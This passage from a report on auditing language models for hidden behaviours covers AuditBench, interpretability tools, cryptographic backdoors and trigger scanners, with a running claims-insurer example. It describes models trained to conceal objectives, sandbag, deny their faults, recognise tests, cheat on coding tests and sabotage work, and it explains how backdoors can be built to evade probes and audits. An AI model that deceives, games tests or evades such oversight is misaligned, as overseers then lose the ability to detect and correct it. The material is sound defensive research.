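The logit lens needs no training. Every layer of an LLM passes on the same number of activations, so the auditor can take them from a middle layer and apply the token weights normally used after the last layer. Suppose the toy model had an earlier layer with activations of −0.4 and 0.2. The score for looking up the order would be 2.0 × (−0.4) + 1.0 × 0.2 = −0.6, and the score for escalating the case would be 1.0 × (−0.4) + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.2. Escalating would score higher at that layer, and later layers would have reversed the ranking. An auditor may sometimes see a word at a middle layer that the final answer leaves out.

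To make a steering vector, the auditor runs two texts that differ in one respect, such as an honest and a dishonest answer to the same question, and subtracts the second text's activations from the first's. If the honest answer produces activations of 0.9 and 0.7 and the dishonest one 0.3 and 0.9, the difference is 0.6 and −0.2. The auditor then adds a multiple of that difference to the activations while the model answers new questions. At a strength of 0.75, activations of 1.0 and 0.5 become 1.45 and 0.35. If the direction corresponds to honesty, the steered model may output information that the unsteered model withholds.

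An activation oracle is an LLM that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that researchers can train oracles only on questions whose answers they already know, such as questions about what the model has just read in its system prompt. Auditors looking for hidden behaviours don't know the right answers, so they have to hope that the oracle's skill carries over.

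### The auditing game

Researchers test whether these tools work by planting a secret in a model and asking other people to find it. In the game Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, the secret concerned a reward model, a second model that scores answers during training. Reward models make mistakes. For example, one that overrates long answers will reward a model for padding.

The model in the game had the hidden objective of exploiting such mistakes. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an open copy that other researchers built. They trained it on invented documents and examples of the behaviour, then trained it further not to disclose the objective. The copy has 52 separate behaviours that all serve the same goal.

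*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the original without knowing what was in it, and three found the objective.

A later game at AISI went worse for the auditors. One side trained models to perform badly on purpose in ability tests (sandbagging), and the other side tried to identify those models. Shenoy and colleagues report that none of ten detection methods, some black-box and some white-box, identified them reliably. Auditors may find a model with dozens of odd habits more easily than one that scores lower than it could. Games with human players are also hard to repeat, because the players can't play again once they know the answer.

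### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human teams with an LLM agent, which keeps no memory between runs, and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are conspicuous, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, some models invent citations on AI safety, some slightly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

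All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Of these, 28 were trained on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour. The other 28 were trained on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional AI model with that behaviour.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained them not to. They used a program to trick the models into confessing, and another model to rewrite the confessions as harmless answers. They then trained some models on the harmless answers alone (supervised fine-tuning) and the rest with KTO, which also penalised the original confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of suppressing confessions gave 56 models.

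In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that the confession rate before KTO was about 51% for the models trained on documents and 9% for those trained on conversations. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

Many of the benchmark's KTO models accidentally learned to continue after their answer and invent the user's next message. This happened because of a mistake in the training data, where on average 11.2% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. The results below come from the corrected version.

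The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target and give it standing instructions, and in most set-ups it gets one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must name ten possible behaviours, and another model judges whether any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran this 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Investigator's tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
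| Chat and scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Chat and scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The top three rows use black-box techniques, in which the target continues raw text, writes the user's side of a conversation, or continues an answer someone else started. "Scaffolded" means a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts and gives the investigator all the results. Without the helper, these techniques did no better than plain chat.

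The best result, from scaffolded text completion, depends heavily on how the models learned their behaviour. The technique succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models trained on documents, but in an average of only about 31% of runs on those trained on conversations. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own fault will sometimes reproduce one when it continues raw text. A supplier's model might have acquired a fault without training on any such documents, so it would have none to reproduce.

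White-box tools helped mainly on the easier models. On models trained on documents and then given supervised fine-tuning against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models with the same fine-tuning, they changed it by less than one percentage point. On the KTO models, they made the investigator slightly worse. The conversation-trained KTO models were the hardest group, and no tool of any kind improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points there.

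The result is disappointing for anyone who hoped that activations would be harder to disguise than text. The white-box tools lost their small advantage after the training against confession, even though that training used only prompts and answers and was not designed to hide anything from them.

But part of the white-box tools' weakness may come from how the investigator used them. It could not choose the inputs for the sparse autoencoder, the logit lens or the activation oracle, and instead received a fixed report on the model's activations at one layer for 50 general questions. A model that behaves oddly only towards Anthropic's researchers may show nothing odd in its activations when it answers a general question. None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find that behaviour. Scaffolded user sampling revealed it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the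 target model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

The scoring is also generous. An auditor who gives a supplier ten suspicions, at most one of which is likely to be right, has provided a list of things to test rather than a finding.

### Why good evidence may not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also judged each tool's output separately, without an investigator agent. They found that several tools produced clear evidence of the hidden behaviour but still didn't help the agent find it, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

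The agent sometimes made little use of its tool. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When the agent could write the start of the target's answer, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway.

Other tools misled the agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its effort on those. On the easiest group of models, this put its success rate 11 percentage points below its rate with plain chat. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target model only about a third as often as agents that didn't.

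Agents sometimes failed even when they had read good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which were related to the cheating, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. A judge who already knows the answer can easily see that such a feature is relevant, but an investigator first has to think of cheating as a possibility.

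The same would happen at the insurer. If the model secretly favoured one repair company, a list of features might include "repair services" and "water damage", which look normal in a claims assistant.

An investigator agent can make use of evidence that suggests a specific topic. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only in discussions of particular laws. The agent found this in one of 16 runs with plain chat and in eight with the sparse autoencoder, whose list included AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle and 15 with scaffolded prefilling.

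A stronger investigator would probably close some of this gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues suggest. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and much more capable ones are now available. Shenoy and colleagues used the same standard investigator for their own tool, so their work also doesn't show whether a stronger one would help. A more capable investigator should be better at choosing when to use a tool and at thinking of hypotheses, but it can't recover a behaviour that left no trace in the activations the tool recorded.

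### Training a model to reveal a behaviour

An auditor with access to the weights can also train the model as part of the examination. Shenoy and colleagues made several hundred copies of a model and gave each one a known behaviour. They then trained a single small set of extra weights, called the introspection adapter, that makes every copy describe its own behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the adapter to a new copy whose behaviour is unknown and ask it to describe that behaviour.

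On AuditBench, an investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. These figures appear to be from before the benchmark was corrected, so the 59% is not comparable with the 58.0% above.

With the adapter, the rebuilt model from the auditing game disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours but never the objective behind them. Without the adapter, it disclosed two. On AISI's sandbagging models, 33.0% of the answers claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of the answers from other misaligned models that don't underperform. One such answer is therefore very weak evidence that a model is sandbagging.

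The adapter works less well on behaviours that were already in the model before anyone made the copies. The rate of correct descriptions fell from 22% to 8% in one test and from 26% to 10% in another. The adapter would suit an insurer that buys a fine-tuned version of an open model and wants to know what the fine-tuning added.

Limited-parameter finetuning measures how little training is enough to bring out a behaviour that the auditor suspects. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, proceed as follows:

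1. They collect a few hundred examples that show the suspected behaviour openly.
2. They fine-tune the model on these examples, usually for 100 steps, but update only a random fraction p of the trainable weights.
3. Another model scores how strongly the behaviour appears in answers to new prompts.
4. They repeat the fine-tuning with all the trainable weights and divide the first score by the second:

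   R = score with fraction p / score with all weights

5. They compare R with the result for a model, or a behaviour, where they expect nothing hidden.

If the model scores 32 after training on 5% of the weights and 50 after training on all of them, R is 32/50, or 0.64. The idea is that a model that already has the behaviour somewhere needs only a little training to show it everywhere, while other models have to learn it from scratch. The choice of p, the fraction of weights trained, matters a lot because no model learns anything if p is too small, and every model learns the behaviour if it is too large.

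Kane and colleagues began with five pairs of small models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for example by leaving out an obvious safety warning, but only when its standing instructions said that nobody would review its answers. The researchers could not tell the two models in a pair apart using ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 answers each, but they could tell them apart in all five pairs by fine-tuning 5% of the weights.

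The method also worked on seven AuditBench behaviours, in versions built on a smaller model, even though the examples were related only in topic to what the models hid. For the model that opposed AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and argued for rapid release. But Kane and colleagues chose these seven behaviours partly because they were clearly visible before any fine-tuning, which probably made them easier cases.

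They also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Other researchers had searched a huge number of prompts and found that Qwen3.6-35B sometimes falsely claims to have run code. The same search found no prompt that made it verbally attack users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

This could make the search for a secret loyalty much smaller. The auditor doesn't need to know what situation activates the loyalty, so 1,000 tests would cover 1,000 companies, while questioning the model could take 2 million audits. Each run on the small models took at most 89 minutes on one chip. At two runs per test, 1,000 tests would take up to about 3,000 hours of chip time. A large supplier could easily provide that, though its models are far bigger.

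Kane and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit and haven't established how often it raises a false alarm or misses a real behaviour. The method also doesn't reveal what triggers the behaviour. The insurer could try it on the original weights behind its backup LLM, but this would not detect a change that somebody made while compressing them.

### Internal examination before a release

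Anthropic used a newer tool when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release in 2026. The tool, a natural language autoencoder, replaces the sparse autoencoder's dictionary with ordinary English. One copy of the model turns an activation into a short description, and another copy turns the description back into an activation. As Anthropic explains, nobody can check directly what an activation encodes, so training rewards a description if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it. The measure of quality is

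FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

FVE stands for the fraction of variance explained. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a tool that always returned the average activation would score 0. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report values of 0.6 to 0.8, so the descriptions lose 20% to 40% of the variance.

The clearest contribution was to help diagnose why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions suggested that the model had classed the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. This led the company to faulty training data, in which somebody had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The text alone would have shown the switch in language, but probably not the assumption about the user.

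The tool also found cases where the activations indicated that the model was in a test although its text never mentioned one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't confirm these readings directly, but they appeared more often on tests than on real conversations, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. In the audit of Mythos Preview, the tool's descriptions showed the model reasoning about how its answers would be graded, again without writing about it.

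These help explain a model, but the insurer can't tell from them whether a bad reading would have stopped a release. The reviewer can ask the supplier which version it examined, what it found inside the model, and what it changed as a result. Anthropic also examined its own product with its own tool. It has published the training code and versions of the tool for several open models, so outsiders can test the method, though not on Claude.

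Descriptions of activations often contain false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, a description might name a king the text never mentions. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) traces the problem to the training objective, which rewards a description for containing enough to rebuild the activation but doesn't penalise false additions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust the general theme more than the details, and give more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. They also confirm important readings by other means, such as editing a description and checking whether the model's output changes. Changing a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" in this way worked about half the time.

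More training doesn't necessarily help. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether the tool could detect that a hint had misled a model or that a model had made something up without saying so. All the results improved early in training, but some later got worse.

Cost is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because reviewers often don't need a description of every token. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.7 million descriptions from cases of prompt injection and concealment. On three of its four datasets, describing 5% of the tokens was almost as likely to reveal the threat as describing all of them.

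Agents with natural language autoencoders also beat the alternatives at finding the objective in the model that Marks and colleagues built, and could find it without seeing the model's training data. This result looks better than the AuditBench results for white-box tools, but it comes from one model.

### Words that a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) improves on the logit lens, which wrongly treats every layer as storing information in the same way. Suppose an earlier layer of the toy model holds 0.5 and 1.0, and the later layers swap them. At the earlier layer, the logit lens would score looking up the order as 2.0 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 1.0 = 2.0, but the final score is 2.5.

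Their Jacobian lens corrects for this by measuring how a small change in one layer's activations affects the final layer, now and at later tokens. It averages the effect over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (change in final activations / change in this layer's activations)

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J h))

W holds the token weights, and norm is the model's usual rescaling step. In the toy example, J would swap the two numbers back. The result is a ranked list of words that the activations make the model more likely to write at some point, even if it never writes them in this conversation.

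When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, the lens showed that the model had marked them as a prompt injection. In one model that researchers had trained to misbehave, it showed words such as "reward" and "bias", and in another, "secretly" and "trick". During some safety tests, it showed "fake" or "fictional". When the researchers removed those representations from the activations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed. An auditor could use this method to test how a model behaves when it doesn't recognize that it is being tested. Better test scenarios can only partly prevent that recognition.

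Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. Apart from some extensions, it finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise. It also covers only the computation that the model can put into words. Anthropic says that when researchers blocked this part, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex reasoning.

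A backdoor that approves any claim containing an odd phrase might need no complex reasoning, so the lens could miss it. The lens seems better suited to detecting planned deception than an automatic response to a trigger. The insurer's supplier could run the lens on a disputed claim and report whether anything like "injection" or "trick" appeared while the model read the email. If it did, staff should review the claim again.

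## Judging what an internal examination leaves unproven

Suppose an outside auditor examines the insurer's hosted model with every tool described so far and reports finding no hidden behaviour. The insurer's reviewer has to decide how much to trust that report.

A report that a model has a hidden behaviour is easier to judge than a report that it has none. If the auditor says that the model favours one repair company whenever a customer mentions water damage, the reviewer can ask for the conversations and repeat them, without having to trust the tool that led the auditor to suspect it. A report of no hidden behaviour is a claim about every input the model could receive, and the auditor has tried only some of them. The strength of a clean result depends on how often the audit would have found a hidden behaviour if there had been one.

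### A clean audit in numbers

Suppose 50 of 1,000 models (5%) have a hidden behaviour, and the auditor checks every alarm and discards the false ones, so no good model fails. A tool that catches 58% of cases finds 29 of the 50 bad models and passes the other 21, along with the 950 good ones. A model that passes then has a 21 in 971 chance, or 2.2%, of having a hidden behaviour. A tool that catches 22% finds 11 bad models and passes 39, so the chance rises to 39 in 989, or 3.9%.

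If p is the probability before the audit and s the share of cases the tool catches, the general formula is

P(hidden behaviour after a clean audit) = p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + 1 − p)

| Probability before the audit | Tool catches 22% | Tool catches 58% | Tool catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 16.3% | 9.5% | 1.2% |

The starting probability matters at least as much as the tool. Nobody has measured it for commercial models, so the 5% is a guess. A reviewer who would not raise the assistant's payment limit at 5% has little reason to raise it at 3.9%.

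The 58% is the success rate of the best AuditBench tool, and the 22% is the average Sheshadri and colleagues report for all their tools on the hardest group of models. The best tool was a black-box one, so 58% overstates how often an examination of activations succeeds.

### Why these rates may not apply to a real model

All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make them too easy to audit. They cite evidence that fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's internal representations. A fault that emerged gradually over training might be spread more widely. They also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and the averages appear to include those 12.

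The investigator always names ten suspicions, so the benchmark contains no clean results. The calculation above assumes that a real auditor would test all ten and recognise the right one.

The true catch rate could also be higher than the benchmark's, because a supplier can use a stronger investigator and knows its own training data. Sheshadri and colleagues say that nobody knows which of their training methods best imitates the difficulty of auditing a future frontier model. A reviewer who applies the benchmark's 58% to the hosted model is therefore guessing both the starting probability and the catch rate.

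Repeating an audit with the same tool helps less than it seems to, because the tool tends to miss the same behaviours each time. Using plain chat, the benchmark's investigator identified models that withhold information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs, but models that agree with users' mistakes in only 17 of 64.

If the hidden behaviour is equally likely to be either of these two behaviours, one run misses it 39.8% of the time on average. If a second run were independent of the first, both would miss it 15.9% of the time (0.398 × 0.398). Calculating the chance of two misses separately for each behaviour and then averaging gives 27.2%, almost all of it from the behaviour that is harder to find. Two clean runs therefore lower the probability of a hidden behaviour from 5% to 1.4%, while independent runs would have lowered it to 0.8%.

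### What the tools leave unexplained

Better tools would raise the catch rate, but several separate problems keep it below 100%.

Tools explain only part of a model's computation, and what they do show can mislead. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied small models in which a fixed trigger phrase makes the model continue an English text in French or German. Sparse autoencoder features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. But in two of the three places the researchers looked inside the model, switching those features off rarely stopped the change of language, and switching them on rarely caused it. Features in the residual stream, the running total that each layer adds to, had more control over the output. An auditor who finds a "trigger feature" and disables it may therefore leave the backdoor working.

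A backdoor can also share components with the model's normal functions. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined similar language-switching triggers in models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They compared the ten attention heads (the parts of a layer that carry information between positions) that matter most for the trigger with the ten that matter most for the output language in normal use. Depending on the model, three to six heads appeared in both groups. Lasnier and colleagues hope that defenders can exploit this overlap, but for now an auditor looking for a suspicious extra circuit may see only the circuits the model normally uses for language.

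Many tools, including most probes and the fine-tuning test of Kane and colleagues, need examples of the behaviour they are meant to detect. Nobody yet knows how closely the examples for the fine-tuning test have to resemble the real behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes an exception. Its probes predicted, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, even when researchers had fitted them on general contrasting texts that did not contain the trigger. But those were laboratory models with a known backdoor, so it is unclear how well such probes would work elsewhere.

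Auditors of a model that nobody has tampered with also have no complete list of its flaws to check their results against. Kane and colleagues tested Google's Gemma 3 27B, which sometimes expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. Training 15% to 25% of the trainable weights on examples of distress brought it out about as fully as training all of them, which did not happen with two comparison models. The method had detected a flaw that nobody planted, but the researchers could confirm this only because others had already found the flaw another way. Flaws that every method misses remain unknown, so nobody can calculate what share of natural flaws an audit catches.

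Finally, somebody can train a model against the tool.

### A backdoor trained to evade inspection

In *What the Model Cannot See*, Mark Russinovich of Microsoft (2026) describes models he built to ignore any text between two particular markers. They leave the marked text out of summaries and answer questions as if it were absent. Such a backdoor in the claims assistant could make it ignore a fraud warning in a customer's file, and the claim would look ordinary.

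He tested several ways to detect this on six "hardened" models with 4 to 120 billion parameters, which he had also trained to evade probes.

| Check | Does the auditor need to know the markers? | Result on the hardened models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's answers | No | No measurable trace of the hidden text |
| Hiding test facts between the markers and asking about them | Yes | Exposes the backdoor within a few questions |
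| Probing activations for the content of the hidden text | Yes | Close to chance on all six |
| Measuring attention to the hidden text | Yes | Abnormally low on all six |
| Screening a list of possible markers | The right pair must be on the list | Ranked the right pair first every time |
| Searching for the markers from scratch | No | Never found them |

In two simpler versions of the backdoor, a probe identified the hidden content 57% and 79% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing, even though the models denied having seen it. In the hardened models, the probe's accuracy fell to between 2.2% and 4.5%.

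The attention check still worked. It divides how much the positions after the hidden text draw on that text by how much they draw on an equally long passage just before it. The six original models had ratios between 0.76 and 1.97. None of the hardened models was above 0.43, and the lowest were around 0.0002. One of the simpler backdoors had a ratio of 1.01, well within the original models' range, but a probe caught it. An auditor who used only one of the two checks would have missed some of the backdoored models.

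Russinovich also tried three ways of making a backdoor that would evade both checks, and none worked. One produced a model with a normal attention ratio, but the model had practically stopped ignoring the hidden text. The same approach on another model left the backdoor partly working, with 29% of test facts still hidden, but a probe could easily read the hidden text. He says he has not shown the trade-off to be fundamental, so a better attacker might still evade both checks.

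Ordinary quality tests would give little warning of a backdoor, since five of the six hardened models lost at most 1.6 points on any of three standard benchmarks. Compressing one model to 4 bits neither removed the backdoor nor hid its attention pattern, so an auditor could check for that pattern in the insurer's backup LLM. The markers that the insurer's template already puts around each email are an obvious pair to screen.

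### Backdoors with a proof behind them

A failed search for a cleverer attack doesn't show that none exists. For some kinds of model, cryptographers have proved that one does.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key. The key lets the company reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount, so it could sell approvals.

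A backdoor is undetectable, in the formal sense, if no efficient program can tell the doctored classifier from one produced by honest training. "Efficient" means that the program's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The definition has two versions, one for inspectors who can only send inputs and one for inspectors who can read everything.

The result for black-box inspectors applies to any classifier. The dishonest trainer adds a check for a digital signature alongside the normal computation. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the check reverses the output. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, so no feasible amount of testing will find an input on which the doctored model differs from the original. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly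 all of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

An inspector who opened this model might notice the signature check, because it is not disguised, but even then could not trigger the backdoor.

The result for white-box inspectors is stronger but much narrower. It covers networks with a single hidden layer whose weights the training method draws at random and never adjusts, so only the final layer learns from the data. The dishonest trainer replaces the random weights with others that contain a secret pattern, but otherwise follows the method exactly and uses the right data. Telling the two sets of weights apart would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard. A version for another type of single-layer network relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

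An LLM has many layers, and training adjusts the weights in all of them. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why its proof for single-layer models doesn't extend to LLMs. In the single-layer case, the distribution of honest weights is known, so "looks like an honest model" has an exact meaning. Nobody can write down that distribution for a pre-trained model. With several layers, the secret signal would also have to survive processing by the later layers.

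*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) gives a white-box result that includes language models, under the added assumption that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. Such obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two programs with the same behaviour and size a scrambled copy came from. The theorem compares the backdoored model with an honest model scrambled in the same way, but ordinary LLMs are not scrambled. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes these constructions as far from practical.

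| Result | Who cannot detect the backdoor | Assumption | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Anyone who can only send inputs | One-way functions | Any classifier |
| Altered random numbers | Anyone, even with the weights and training data | Certain lattice or pattern-finding problems are hard | Networks with one hidden layer of random weights |
| Scrambled model | Anyone, even with the weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation | Networks and language models that the honest developer also scrambles |

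These theorems show that a dishonest trainer can build certain models that pass every feasible test. They therefore rule out a detector that works on every possible network, but not one that works on the models companies sell. None of them shows that a typical LLM has a backdoor, or that every backdoor in an LLM would escape inspection. What can be ruled out may change, since researchers are now studying undetectable backdoors in deep networks.

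Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept, yet they conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume the risk of a backdoor. Their proofs don't go that far for LLMs with open weights, but the conclusion seems right for the insurer's hosted model, because the insurer has only black-box access. The supplier could put the signature check in the serving software without hiding anything in the weights.

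Some defences don't depend on detection. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that adding random noise to an input can neutralise small secret changes, as long as the noise is larger than the change. The insurer could similarly round every claim to whole euros before the model reads it. This would destroy a signal hidden in the cents, but not one in the wording of the email. A little extra training is less reliable, because Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a trainer can build a network that ordinary further training leaves unchanged.

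### Why a poisoner has a harder job

The theorems apply to an attacker who controls the training itself. Someone who can only add poisoned examples to the data is weaker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves this for attacks in which the secret rule reaches the model only through the examples' labels.

Suppose the attacker wants the model to approve any claim that satisfies a secret rule. The attacker labels 1,000 claims according to the rule, and training on them produces a model that follows it. A defender with 1,000 labelled examples of the same kind could run the same training and get a working copy of the rule. If the rule were too hard for anyone to learn, the attacker's training would fail too.

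Kaneko found this pattern in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the rule depended on a single secret position in the text, but did no better than chance when it depended on a cryptographic secret.

The proof covers reconstructing a backdoor's rule, not detecting that one exists. The defender needs examples known to trigger the backdoor, and the insurer would probably have none until after a theft. Investigators could then reconstruct the rule and block future emails that satisfy it, instead of blocking one phrase at a time.

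### Scanners that recover the trigger

Some scanners need no examples. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack relies on models' tendency to memorise their training data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes how the scanner gets the model to reproduce poisoned examples, looks for phrases that recur, and ranks them by their effect on the model's output and attention. It detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that gives a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

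If the scanner catches 88% of backdoors of this type, a clean scan would lower the probability that the model contains one from 5% to 0.6%, but it would not do the same for other types. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low, and it could be as high as 21%. This uncertainty matters less than it would with other tools, because the scanner outputs a phrase that the auditor can try.

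A trigger is harder to recover when it is a topic or a style. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's underlying idea on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

Another scanner examines a model's weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a calculation on the weights of two small models found part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. It found no part of the trigger in 16 models backdoored by an attacker who knew how the scanner worked, and evading the scanner did not weaken the attack. The weights of at least half of those 16 models still contained traces of the trigger, so an improved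 scanner might catch them. An attacker who read about the improved scanner could then adapt again.

### The case for certifying a model anyway

A defender of certification could reply that most attackers won't go to such lengths. Someone who wants 480 euros from the insurer can forge a receipt much more easily than plant a backdoor in a supplier's model. This is a good argument about ordinary fraud, but it is weaker for an attacker who could reach hundreds of companies through one popular model, because that attacker has more to gain and may find evasion worth the effort.

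Accidental flaws are probably easier to find, because nobody has designed them to escape detection. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on a related case in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide the sabotage, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor held about 2,100 conversations with the models. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to study the results, and he identified all five correctly.

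The automated auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had flagged the incriminating conversations with the other two, but these did not stand out in averages over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. The researcher found them by reading the worst-scoring conversations. An insurer that receives only a summary of its supplier's audit should therefore ask whether a person read the worst transcripts.

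Three catches out of three are also consistent with a true catch rate as low as 37%. Treutlein and colleagues note that they did not test models that hide their intentions or recognise when they are being tested.

The best argument for internal examination is that weak methods can miss different behaviours. Petri's summaries did not help the AuditBench investigator overall, but they raised its success from 17 to 41 of 64 runs on the models that agree with users' mistakes, and lowered it from 60 to 37 on the models that protect animals. If the hidden behaviour is equally likely to be either, one run of plain chat and one with Petri's summaries will both miss it 14.5% of the time, compared with 27.2% for two runs of plain chat. If the probability of a hidden behaviour was 5% beforehand, two clean results lower it to 0.8% when the investigator uses both tools and to 1.4% with plain chat alone.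 Sheshadri and colleagues chose these two behaviours because the tools differ so much on them, so a typical pair of behaviours would show a smaller gain.

Kane and colleagues make the same argument for their fine-tuning test, which works very differently from questioning a model or reading its activations. On the models that ignore marked text, the attention check and the probes also each caught problems the other missed. So an auditor with a fixed budget should usually try a different kind of tool before repeating the first.

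Even a good combination of methods doesn't justify certifying that a model has no hidden behaviour. The supplier could truthfully sign a narrower statement, for instance that a named scanner found no trigger phrase in weights with a particular hash, and that the scanner finds 88% of fixed-response backdoors in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The reviewer can check this statement and see that it is little evidence about a much larger hosted model. If such certificates become valuable, developers and attackers will have a reason to train models to evade the named tools, so auditors should keep some of their methods private and change them between audits.

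## Applying published security standards to a deployed system

The insurer can't obtain a certificate that its model has no hidden behaviour, but it still has to review the whole application before launch and again whenever something important changes. Several organisations publish lists of risks and controls for such reviews. A typical review has seven steps, much like those for reviewing other software.

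| Step | Who does it | Document |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The executive who will sign, with security and legal staff | Scope statement |
| Inventory | The engineers who built the system | List of parts, tools and permissions |
| Threat model | Security staff, with people who know the business | Table of attackers and what each could gain |
| Configuration review | A security engineer | List of settings that differ from the approved ones |
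| Adversarial testing | Testers who did not build the system | Test report that includes every attempt |
| Log review | An auditor, with the staff who run the system | Comparison of the log with outside records |
| Fixes and retest | Engineers make the fixes; the testers repeat the attacks | Action plan with retest results |

In a small company, one person may do several of these jobs, but the people who built the assistant should not be the only ones to test it. OWASP (2025) put the threat model before the choice of tests when it announced its guide to red teaming (testing a system by attacking it). The guide also describes how experienced organisations combine security, AI and legal staff.

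### From the scope to the configuration

The scope statement names the system, its version and the list of risks the reviewer will use. OWASP (2026) published the current edition of the best-known list, its *Top 10 for LLM Applications*, in August 2026. The scope statement should give the edition's year, because the code LLM06 meant "excessive agency" in the 2025 list and means "unbounded consumption" in the new one (Respan, *OWASP LLM Top 10*, 2026). OWASP has a separate list for agents, and a review of the claims assistant needs both lists because the assistant pays claims as well as writing replies.

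Respan sells attack-testing software, but its advice on scope is useful to anyone. It suggests matching each risk to the feature that makes it possible. At the insurer, the payment tool makes excessive agency possible, and the policy index makes retrieval weaknesses possible. If no feature matches a risk, either the risk is irrelevant or the scope is missing a feature.

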